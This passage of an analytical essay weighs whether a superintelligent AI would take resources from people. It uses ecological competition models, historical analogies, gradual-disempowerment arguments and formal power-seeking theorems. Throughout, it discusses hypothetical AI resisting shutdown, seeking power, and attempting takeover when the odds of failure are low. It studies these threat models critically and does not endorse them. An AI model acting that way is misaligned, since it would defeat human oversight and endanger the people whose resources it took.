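where r1 is its fastest possible growth rate. Species 2 follows the same formula with the numbers swapped. The coefficient a12 is the effect of species 2 on species 1. When it is below 1, as NIMBioS's *Interspecific Competition* explains, a member of species 2 harms species 1 less than another member of species 1 would.

To see when both survive, imagine that species 1 is nearly gone and species 2 has reached its full size, K2. Species 1 can recover only if a12·K2 is less than K1. The same test for species 2 gives the other half of the rule, so the two coexist when

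a12 < K1/K2 and a21 < K2/K1

Textbooks often say that two competing species can coexist only if each limits itself more than it limits the other. LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* warns against this wording, which is accurate only if each effect is measured as a fraction of the affected species' maximum growth rate.

The inequalities also show that even weak competition can wipe out a population if the rival is numerous enough. Suppose Earth could support either 10 billion people or a trillion robots, and people had no effect on the robots. The human population would settle at 10 billion minus a12 times a trillion. If a12 is 0.005, 5 billion people remain. If it is 0.01, nobody remains, even though each robot uses up only a hundredth as much of what people need as a person does. If it is zero, all 10 billion remain, however many robots there are.

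In the model, the outcome depends almost entirely on how far the two niches overlap. For people and AI, the overlap would consist of scarce resources that both need and can't both use at once. People need food, fresh water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, while computers need electricity, metals, cooling and physical space. Today the overlap is mostly land, electricity and water. Two species that compete for two resources can coexist if each can survive on less of a different one than its rival can. Machines can also work in a vacuum, where people can't live unaided, which could limit the overlap. It could still become large if machines in space captured the sunlight that now reaches Earth.

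An animal's body largely fixes its niche, but the resources an AI uses would depend on its goals and, as long as the law binds it, on property law. People have some influence over both. The model leaves this out because it treats the coefficients as constants. It also includes only one rival. *The Effect of Intra- and Interspecific Competition on Coexistence in Multispecies Communities* (2016) shows that with several competitors, the outcome depends on how strongly each pair interacts and on the structure of the whole community.

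### What happened to South America's marsupials

In his 1998 book *Robot*, Moravec illustrated his forecast about robot industries with a supposed case of competitive exclusion. In his telling, South America was full of marsupials until a land bridge joined it to North America. Northern placental mammals, with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, then eliminated almost all of the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Joy's 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, made the passage widely known.

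Palaeontologists no longer attribute the extinction of South America's top mammalian predators, the sparassodonts, to competition from placental carnivores. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators*, used 352 fossils from 66 species to estimate how fast species of these close relatives of marsupials appeared and died out. Extinctions began to outpace new species about 17 million years ago, and the group lasted until about 3 million years ago. The extinction rate didn't rise when the first placental carnivores, omnivorous relatives of the raccoon, arrived about 7 million years ago. The likelier rivals, such as cats and dogs, came only after the sparassodonts had died out. The decline instead tracked the loss of prey, a cooling climate and the rise of the Andes.

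Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates where the southern and northern sabre-tooths lived and concluded that the two probably never met. Their main comparison used only 28 fossils, so it can't rule out an encounter.

Almost half of South America's living mammal species descend from northern immigrants, while only about 10% of North America's descend from southern ones. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, trace the imbalance to high extinction among the southern natives, which left fewer of them to move north. In the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute's *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals when Americas collided evident today*, Søren Faurby says he suspects that northern predators killed off some of the natives. But Juan Carrillo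 told Azar (2020) that the view of southern mammals as less competitive is oversimplified. An article in The Conversation connects the old picture of "superior northerners" with colonial attitudes, and notes that opossums, which are marsupials, still live in South America.

Newcomers can displace a similar species, even if Moravec chose a poor example. Grey squirrels, which landowners brought to Britain from North America in the 1870s, have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales. They compete with reds for food and carry a virus that kills reds. Humans, a cleverer newcomer, may also have helped wipe out South America's giant ground sloths and other huge mammals, which vanished about 12,000 years ago. Researchers blame hunting, a changing climate or both, according to *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks*.

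Moravec's marsupial story also assumes a completely free market, a condition that people who repeat it tend to leave out. He didn't think people live in such a market. He thought governments could tax the robot industries and support everyone "in high style", perhaps for a long while. He also didn't see the machines as enemies. The Futurist (1999) quotes him as expecting them to "share our goals and values".

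### Conquest, habitat loss and indifference

Conquest is the most obvious case of deliberate action. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, argues that the stronger party often dictates the future while the weaker one loses all agency. The Spanish conquest of Mexico seems to fit. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Over roughly the next century, the population of the Americas shrank by about 90%, though estimates vary widely.

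Superior ability only partly explains the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Smallpox and other diseases, which the Spaniards brought unintentionally, caused most of the deaths. Cortés also fought alongside tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs. An AI might likewise find human allies who expected to gain from helping it, so it might not need to be stronger than all of humanity combined.

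Some societies that faced stronger Western powers kept their independence. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and Japan adopted foreign technology so quickly that it became an imperial power. These exceptions show that the weaker side does not always lose, but they offer limited reassurance about superintelligence. The Japanese could learn whatever Western engineers knew because they had the same kind of brain, which people and a superintelligence would not. In another respect, the comparison with colonization may be too pessimistic. Colonists wanted the farmland that the inhabitants lived on, so the two groups' needs overlapped almost completely, which may not be true of people and machines.

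People have affected most other species without wanting anything from them. The UN-backed biodiversity panel IPBES concluded in 2019 that people had significantly altered 75% of the world's land surface, that changes in land use had harmed nature on land more than any other cause since 1970, and that about a million species faced extinction. In 2016, Sean Maxwell and colleagues looked at 8,688 threatened or near-threatened species. Farming affected 62% of them, hunting, fishing, logging and other direct harvesting affected 72%, and many species suffered from both. An AI's industry could likewise harm people as a side effect, such as through its waste heat.

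These figures are stronger evidence for premise 4 than for a forecast of extinction. IPBES counted at least 680 vertebrate species that people had driven extinct since 1500, about 1% of known vertebrates. The final toll may be much higher, because five centuries is a short time and the pressure is growing. But most species have so far survived alongside humans, who are far more intelligent, though many survive in smaller numbers and on less land.

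The great apes are the closest biological comparison because they are so similar to people. Campanella (2024) discusses the "gorilla problem", in which the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to a lineage whose intelligence later marginalised the gorillas. Hunters, farmers and loggers have since reduced the numbers of both gorillas and chimpanzees. Yet the mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes in central Africa increased from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016, because rangers guarded them, vets treated them and tourists paid to see them. Their fate depended on people during both the decline and the recovery, and premise 4 is only about this kind of dependence. The recovery also shows that a weaker species can benefit when even a minority of the stronger one values it. However, it came only after people had taken most of the forest, and people decided how much the gorillas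 got back.

A third possibility is that the stronger party hardly notices the weaker one, as with people and ants. A builder may pour concrete over a nest, but ants as a whole thrive alongside people and outnumber them by more than a million to one. But ants need very little, breed fast and live in the gaps that people leave. Eight billion people with farms and cities would be much harder for an AI to overlook.

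People can also talk to AI, which they can't do with ants. The researcher Katja Grace points out that ants could do useful jobs for people, such as working in spaces too small for a hand, if someone could make them an offer. But Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them. An ant colony that somehow gained command of a human engineer would have little idea what to ask for.

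### Dependence without a hostile act

A dependent population can shrink quickly once it stops being useful, as happened to horses in the United States. The US agricultural census counted about 25 million horses and mules on farms in 1920 and about 3 million in 1959, after tractors, trucks and cars had taken over their work. No one set out to eliminate them, but owners sent many to slaughter and stopped breeding animals that cost more to feed than they earned. The country now has roughly 7 million horses, most of which people keep for riding, racing or company rather than for work.

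The comparison with horses is a good one only if people first lose powers that horses never had. People own nearly all the world's property, make its laws and decide for themselves whether to have children, whereas horses owned nothing and their owners decided whether they bred.

Cattle have done better in numbers, because people still want beef and milk. There are about 1.5 billion of them, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. Being useful protected cattle but gave them no control over their lives, and cheap meat grown from cells could end that protection. If an AI kept people alive because they were useful, humanity would avoid extinction but still be disempowered.

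*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people, who now hold all the power, could end up in such a position without any AI trying to seize power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but mainly because these systems have never been able to run without people. If AI replaces people in nearly every role, both kinds of influence weaken.

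About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, people lose those wages, and companies produce for whoever has the money instead. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators had a reason to keep many of their subjects healthy, educated and reasonably content. An automated army wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd. Beliefs that ruined the people who held them used to die out with those people, but an ideology that spreads among AI systems can survive without human followers.

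Competition speeds up this process. A company that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Attempts to fix one system can also weaken another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, this keeps people from starving but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. The paper compares this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which have gained new tools and audiences but remain marginal in the states around them. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, which is the outcome Moravec described.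 Whether wages would fall below the cost of subsistence is a question for economic models.

This route to a conflict over resources doesn't need an intelligence explosion, or an AI that wants more energy for itself, because companies and states already want growth. It also involves fewer malicious actors who could be stopped. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and the work of many agents, and expects much of the remedy to lie in how society integrates AI and provides for people's needs. A late remedy might fail because people could already depend on the machines. In an older warning that Joy quotes, the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski predicted that people would rely on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

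The best real-world evidence for the mechanism comes from states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens, but the record is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Several Gulf monarchies allow their citizens little political power but pay them generously, which resembles relative disempowerment far more than absolute. Retired people in rich democracies also do little paid work, yet they have considerable political influence. None of these examples is decisive, because people still staff the armies and ministries in all these countries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when people no longer do that work.

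The competitive pressure can also be resisted. If the law requires every company in a market to keep human oversight, no company gains by dropping it, and labour laws already work this way. Getting rival countries to accept such a rule is much harder. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, observes that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A process that takes decades would give people many chances to interrupt it, though they would have to notice it while they still had the power to act. Kulveit and colleagues said in 2025 that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, but that doesn't make the outcome inevitable.

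### The parable of the bees

In Bostrom's fable, sparrows go looking for an owl chick to raise as their servant before they know how to tame an owl. Critics of such stories have answered with a parable about bees. In 10,000 BC, some clever bees warn the others that humans will one day be powerful enough to wipe them out, perhaps by accident. They are right about that power, but they don't know whether humans will exterminate bees, ignore them or look after them, or what bees could do about it. People needed pollinators and honey, and they now keep about 100 million hives, though pesticides and the loss of wild flowers have harmed many wild bees.

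The critics go further and conclude that catastrophe is unlikely. Most species that live alongside a more powerful one cooperate with it, avoid it or go unnoticed. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to work with them or avoid them, so the critics see no reason to expect a worse pattern than the one in nature.

That conclusion depends heavily on which cases one counts. People and deep-sea plankton coexist peacefully because they hardly ever meet, and counting millions of such pairs makes coexistence look like the normal result. Large animals whose habitat people wanted to farm have fared much worse. Writers who cite only the dodo and the Aztecs make the opposite mistake. Greater ability also makes cooperation easier to arrange but partners easier to replace. People keep bees partly because other ways of pollinating crops are expensive, whereas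 a superintelligence might have a substitute for anything people could offer.

The parable is more useful for testing whether a warning helps anyone decide what to do. Unlike bees, people can choose whether to build their rival, how to train it and whether to connect it to factories and weapons, and they can study weaker versions first. A warning is useful if it changes one of those choices.

None of the cases above shows how well such choices work. Farmers bred docile cattle, but the farmers were stronger from the start. The closest case of a weaker party designing a stronger one may be people founding states and companies, which are far more powerful than any individual. These institutions have often served people well, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, that is largely because they couldn't run without people.

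## Proofs about whether AI agents would seek ever more resources

How much a superintelligence would take from people depends partly on how much it wants. Premise 5 holds that more energy, matter and space always serve its goals. Researchers cannot check this by observing a superintelligence, but they can describe an idealised agent mathematically and prove what it would choose.

Omohundro's 2008 argument began with a chess-playing robot. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess can't win while it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. More computing power would help it play better, so it also has a reason to acquire more. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, meaning that a system will have them unless its designers counteract them.

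In 2012 Bostrom listed five things that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal: surviving, keeping its current goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He paired this list with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If both are right, people could predict part of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its final goal.

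Bostrom inferred that because things like resources are useful, many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study this thesis and, like Thorstad, rejects the inference. Gallow adds that getting power has drawbacks and risks. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but trying to become one would take too much time and could easily fail.

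Theorists usually weigh such drawbacks against the benefits by assuming an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

### Taking from one region to use in another

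Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and MIRI's Nate Soares published one of the earliest proofs in 2015. Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent decides what to do in each region and how many resources to put into it. It values each region's state separately and adds up the values. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that returns all the resources the agent puts in, and sometimes more.

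They proved three results:

1. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, adding a cheap lunch there never makes an optimal plan worse.
2. If the extra resources would also let it gain something elsewhere, every optimal plan draws resources from that region.
3. If it does care about the region, but the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most c to it, every optimal plan still draws resources from there once the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

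The result with c puts the comparison in premise 6 into numbers.

The paper's example is a universe made of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1, and can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1 anywhere. It wants as many 1s as possible but values them more in some regions. People live in a region of 100 ones, and another region has 100 zeros. If the agent values the other region only slightly more, giving each 1 a weight of 1 there and 0.9 in the human region, it scrambles every 1 in the human region and leaves people with nothing, because using the energy to make a 1 in the other region gains it 0.1 per bit.

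This harsh outcome depends on the agent adding up 1s. If the value of a region instead grew with the square root of its number of 1s, each additional 1 would add less than the one before. With the same weights, the agent would then leave about 45 of the 100 ones in the human region. Even with a weight of only 0.1, it would leave one there. The shape of the utility function can therefore matter more than a small difference in how much the agent cares about the human region.

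An agent that cared a great deal about the region would still interfere with people by filling it with 1s, even though they might need some of the zeros. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think something similar would happen in reality, because human preferences are complicated and a machine's preferences would be independent of them. Thorstad replies that the theorems don't support either claim. He also finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, and compares this to grinding coffee beans every morning with little concern for the beans. The weights in the model come from outside, so designers could give the human region a large one, and the agent would then move resources towards people.

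That fix is easy only in a model where someone can set the weight directly. MIRI's case for premise 6 is that developers can't do this with a neural network, whose goals emerge from training. So the proof shows what follows if an AI cares too little about people, but not whether it would care too little. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reasonably expect anyone who thinks an indifferent AI would leave people alone to argue that the resources people live on aren't worth the effort of taking.

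### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, assume nothing about whether the agent cares about people and ask what most goals have in common. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. It counts later rewards for less, multiplying them by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. The power of a state is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

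power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V − R)

V is the largest discounted total that the agent could collect from that state on. R is the reward for the state itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The fraction turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and collects that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, whose reward averages 2/3. Having two states to choose from therefore gives an agent more power than shutdown does.

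Turner and colleagues proved a general version for an agent that has to enter one of two separate parts of its environment, where the larger part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the smaller part. Entering the larger part is optimal for most sets of rewards, in the sense that if any set of rewards is reassigned among the states in every possible way, at least as many reassignments favour the larger part as favour the smaller one. Shutdown typically leaves an agent with a single state, so avoiding it is optimal for most sets of rewards.

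A small example shows where the tendency comes from. An agent chooses between a branch that leads to outcome A and a larger branch that later lets it pick B, C or D. Its utilities are random, so each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. It prefers the larger branch unless A is its favourite, which gives a probability of 3/4. Counting reassignments gives the same answer. Of the 24 ways to assign four different utilities to the four outcomes, 6 give A the highest utility and 18 give it to B, C or D.

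This proves a tendency, but it doesn't measure how much power the agent seeks. The answer is 3/4 whether the outcomes are four sandwiches or B, C and D each involve conquering a continent. The agent also doesn't keep its extra options, because it picks one of the three and gives up the rest.

The example also makes the larger branch free. Suppose that utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that entering the larger branch costs the agent c. The probability that it still prefers that branch is

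3/4 − c + c⁴/4

This is about 65% at a cost of 0.1 and about 50% at 0.25. A moderate cost eliminates the tendency, so a forecast about real AI has to account for the cost of gaining power.

An agent has a reason to keep its options open only if it cares about later rewards. At γ = 0 it cares only about its next state, and Turner and colleagues note that the number of options beyond that state then makes no difference.

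Thorstad objects to predicting AI behaviour by counting states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting sheep in different ways. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most sets of rewards favour entering it. In the example above, splitting A into nine versions of counting sheep would give the formerly smaller branch nine of the twelve outcomes, and the agent would now prefer it with probability 3/4. Thorstad argues that if real AI would behave like this, people could make it safe by telling it about Dreamland, and that if a clever AI would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then merely counting states was never a good guide to what AI would do.

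The second answer seems right, and it brings the question back to the AI's goals, because the number of distinct outcomes in a branch depends on which differences the AI cares about. An AI that wanted to reshape the galaxy would see an enormous number of futures in the branch where it keeps its power, and only one in the branch where it counts sheep. An AI that only wanted to summarise a document well might see very little difference between the two branches.

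Thorstad also doubts that reassigning an agent's values shows much about how training could have turned out. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more reassignments that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to be a criminal. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal agents to ones that learn their behaviour, but how closely training resembles a random draw of goals is still an empirical question.

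For premise 5, the largest gap is that the theorems aren't about resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad sees two problems with inferring that conjecture from their theorems. An agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, and removing people might close options as well as open them, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

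### Random desires and weak biases

Gallow accepts much of Bostrom's argument, including that an AI's desires could be a random draw from all possible desires, and then checks which of the five instrumental goals follow. Gallow assumes that no possible world is likely to satisfy the agent better than any other, that high and low satisfaction are equally likely, and that knowing how much the agent likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes another. The agent may also care how an outcome comes about; for example, an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the planet.

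On these assumptions, an agent making a single choice between any two actions is equally likely to choose either, even if one brings vast resources. With three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50% chance. Random desires therefore don't make any one action inevitable in such a decision.

Gallow does find three biases:

- **Less left to chance.** An action with many possible results has an expected utility that averages over all of them, so it tends to be middling. An action with a predictable result is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. In one illustration with three actions, the agent's chances of choosing them range from 29% to 38%.
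- **Keeping its desires.** An agent that keeps its desires can later pick whichever of two prizes it now likes better. If changed desires would lead it to one particular prize, it loses that choice. When its utilities for the three possible results all come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.
- **More choices later.** Suppose that the agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, over five days. It waits on the first day unless the first prize is its favourite, so it waits with probability 4/5. This is the same reasoning as in the example with four outcomes.

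Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes goal preservation, though even that is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

A bias towards later choices is easy to confuse with a wish to survive. Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show the difference. The agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if it lives. More plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play, despite the risk of death. Gallow also warns that an option can be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

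Gallow's even odds between actions are less reassuring than they seem, because most of the best plans can begin with the same step even when any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. This happens when the agent waits for a later prize. If most of an AI's best plans began with acquiring energy, that would be enough for convergence on it.

It is also unrealistic to assume that an agent's liking one world gives no information about whether it likes another. Under that assumption, an agent that loves a world with a million paperclips is no more likely than any other agent to love a world with a million and one. People's desires don't work like this, and the goals of trained AI probably don't either. An AI that wants more of something that takes energy to make will tend to prefer futures in which it has more energy. Knowing that an AI's goals involved producing things in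 quantity would therefore support a forecast that it will seek resources, even though Gallow shows that pure ignorance about its goals does not.

### Tarsney's grain of truth

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. His agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that it prefers some outcomes to others, that nothing is known in advance to favour one outcome over another, and that no utility function is ruled out. He doesn't need Gallow's assumption that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, and his agent doesn't collect rewards step by step as Turner's does.

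In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, that probability is 1. In the example with four outcomes, the probability of choosing the larger branch is only 3/4 because that branch leaves out A. An agent that could choose from all four outcomes would have no reason to prefer a branch with fewer outcomes.

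These results cover some of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed, so survival gives it at least as much power. I. J. Good showed that free information never hurts an agent, because the agent can ignore it. Extra money, energy or computing power would give the agent more power if they raised its chances of achieving every possible goal. Tarsney concedes that this last assumption is a considerable idealisation.

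Gallow's agent never faces such a certainty because, unlike Tarsney's, it may care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Tarsney acknowledges that an AI with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse it even when it would help, in which case no instrumental goal would be certain. Training an AI to dislike some means, as well as some results, could therefore affect whether it seeks power, if the dislike persisted in situations that training didn't cover.

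Tarsney's first main finding about prediction is that there is often no way to rank an agent's options by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two kinds of power. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Their expected utilities are as follows.

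| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance at the one good outcome. We can't say which option an agent would regard as more power without knowing which kind of agent it is. Tarsney proved more generally that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a random agent is more likely to choose. Real choices usually involve such trade-offs. For example, a person who pursues political power gives up a quiet private life, and may fail.

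He also finds that these trade-offs shrink as power becomes nearly absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could get whichever one it liked best, so no position could be better for it. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would do almost as well. Instrumental convergence is therefore more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a real chance of taking over than that of one among many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to control everything. Even near-absolute power might not tempt an AI that already expected to get most of what it wanted, or that would have to give up a great deal to gain that power.

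Premise 5 is therefore most plausible if self-improvement has already made an AI far more capable than people (premise 3) and no law or rival can restrain it (premise 7). So someone who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion should be less worried about instrumental convergence.

Tarsney also leaves open whether an AI that gained power would take it from people. By his definition, several agents can all have absolute power at once. For example, if a group of friends all want mushrooms on their pizza but would give way to anyone who suggested something else, each of them could get any pizza they wanted. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI will have random goals, and says its goals might be safe. But he considers a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence "more than enough to worry about".

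### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that power would help agents with many different goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would probably pursue power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on this third claim, and Thorstad finds that none of the leading arguments establishes it.

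He doesn't dispute Goal Realization. Turner's theorems offer some support for Goal Pursuit, but only where the goal is to survive and keep options open, not to control people. An AI that resists shutdown would be harder to stop once it was doing harm, which matters for whether a takeover would succeed, but it doesn't follow that the AI would attempt one. An AI that wanted to save the whales would also prefer to be in a good position to do so, and would count as seeking power in Turner's sense.

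The theorems don't show how far an agent would go in seeking resources or power, and the argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on this. Most people pursue some money, but hardly any seek to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky distrusts that kind of evidence because nobody has ever offered an unambitious friend the universe. People may never have formed a preference about an option they have never had. This weakens the comparison with ordinary people, whose behaviour can't show whether they would accept or refuse the offer. Yudkowsky himself thinks that some would do nothing with the universe.

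Thorstad is right that nobody has proved Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But a catastrophe doesn't require a wide range of agents to behave this way. If the first superintelligence could take control, the outcome would depend on its goals alone, however restrained most other possible agents might be. An argument about that one system would need evidence about how its developers trained it, which theorems about random agents leave out.

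### Satiable and insatiable goals

The word "always" in premise 5 is too strong. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to invent technology or gather resources would only delay the delivery. Extra resources can't help with a goal if acquiring them takes longer than the goal allows.

Goals without a deadline are harder. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computers in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. People proved it with the help of AI in November 2026, using far less than the planet's resources. Having a proof is a satiable goal. Once a machine with only that goal had found a proof, it could use more computers only to check the proof further and protect it from loss. If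 its goal were instead to find as many proofs as possible, it could always use more computers.

The two kinds of goal lead to different attitudes to risk. Suppose that a takeover would give an AI everything it could want if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. An AI with a satiable goal might already have 99% of what it could get, so it would attempt the takeover only if the chance of failure were below 1%. An AI with an insatiable goal might have only 1% of what it could get with the whole solar system, so it would go ahead even with a 98% chance of failure.

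Satiable goals are therefore a better safeguard against weak AI than against superintelligence. If rivals and governments could defeat an AI one time in ten, an AI that was 99% satisfied would leave them alone. If they could defeat it only one time in a thousand, it would attack to gain the last 1%, unless the takeover had a downside that outweighed that gain, such as harm to people it valued even slightly.

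Yudkowsky gives two technical reasons not to rely on modest goals. He argues that an AI content with "good enough" results is unstable, because building a second AI that tries as hard as possible would also give good enough results, and might be the easiest way to get them. The first AI's goals would therefore not rule out creating a dangerous successor, but it wouldn't necessarily create one. Many harmless plans would satisfy it equally well, and which plan it chose would depend on how it searched.

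Yudkowsky's other argument is that a single insatiable goal, one that the AI can always serve a little better with more energy, is enough to make it seek ever more resources. If training produces a hundred goals that nobody chose, he argues, at least one will probably be insatiable. Whether that is likely depends on the odds for each goal. If each independently had a 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was would be over 99%. With a 0.1% chance each, it would be only about 10%. Yudkowsky also thinks that goals without limits are simpler than goals with limits on space, time and effort, which would make the higher figure more realistic.

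One insatiable goal among a hundred would give an AI a reason to want more energy, which is all that premise 5 requires. But the other ninety-nine goals would also affect whether the AI took the energy that people need. If a set of goals that large is likely to include an insatiable one, it may also include some regard for people, since so much of the training data is about them. That regard might be unwelcome, like a wish to fill people's region with 1s. But an AI with both an insatiable goal and some regard for people could expand into the rest of the solar system and give up only a little by leaving people alone.

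### Whether developers would build such an agent

Pinker has been sceptical of AI takeover scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal and doesn't supply the goal. People often want to dominate each other because natural selection is a competition, but machines that people design need not have that history.

Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies the same. But instrumental convergence means that a machine without that desire could still take control as a means to something else. Turner and colleagues wrote partly in response to the charge that fears of power-seeking come from seeing AI as human, and their agents have no human-like instincts. Pinker's objection is stronger as a doubt about whether a real machine would pursue any goal so single-mindedly.

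Grace (2022) develops that doubt in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pointing out that no physical system can fully maximise utility, because the calculation is too large, so every real system falls somewhere on a range. The range runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also opens windows, to a system that buys research, changes the local culture and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. People are somewhere in between.

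Grace thinks many useful systems could be less goal-directed than people. Such a system could tidy a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It would tidy reliably, but it wouldn't search for strange new ways to do so, and it would have no reason to gather resources. In her terms, a system can behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable without taking every opportunity in the universe to increase Walmart's profits.

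A common reply is that an inconsistent system would notice that its inconsistency was harming it and would turn itself into a consistent maximiser. Grace answers with the example of an AI that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She suspects that most attempts to fix inconsistent preferences would go better than this, but nobody knows how quickly real systems would become consistent, or how consistent they would have to be to cause a disaster.

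She also expects buyers to prefer restrained systems. If maximisers are as hard to direct as the argument for catastrophe requires, they would cause smaller unwelcome surprises long before a large one, and customers would avoid using such systems. Similarly, employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Yudkowsky expects the market to do the opposite. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and he doubts that an AI that gives up easily could do that. Training on harder and harder problems rewards systems for checking their work, trying other routes and persisting after setbacks. He compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which has no emotions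 but fights for every pawn. It would be possible to build a version that gave up a pawn or two when it was certain to win, but that would be no simpler.

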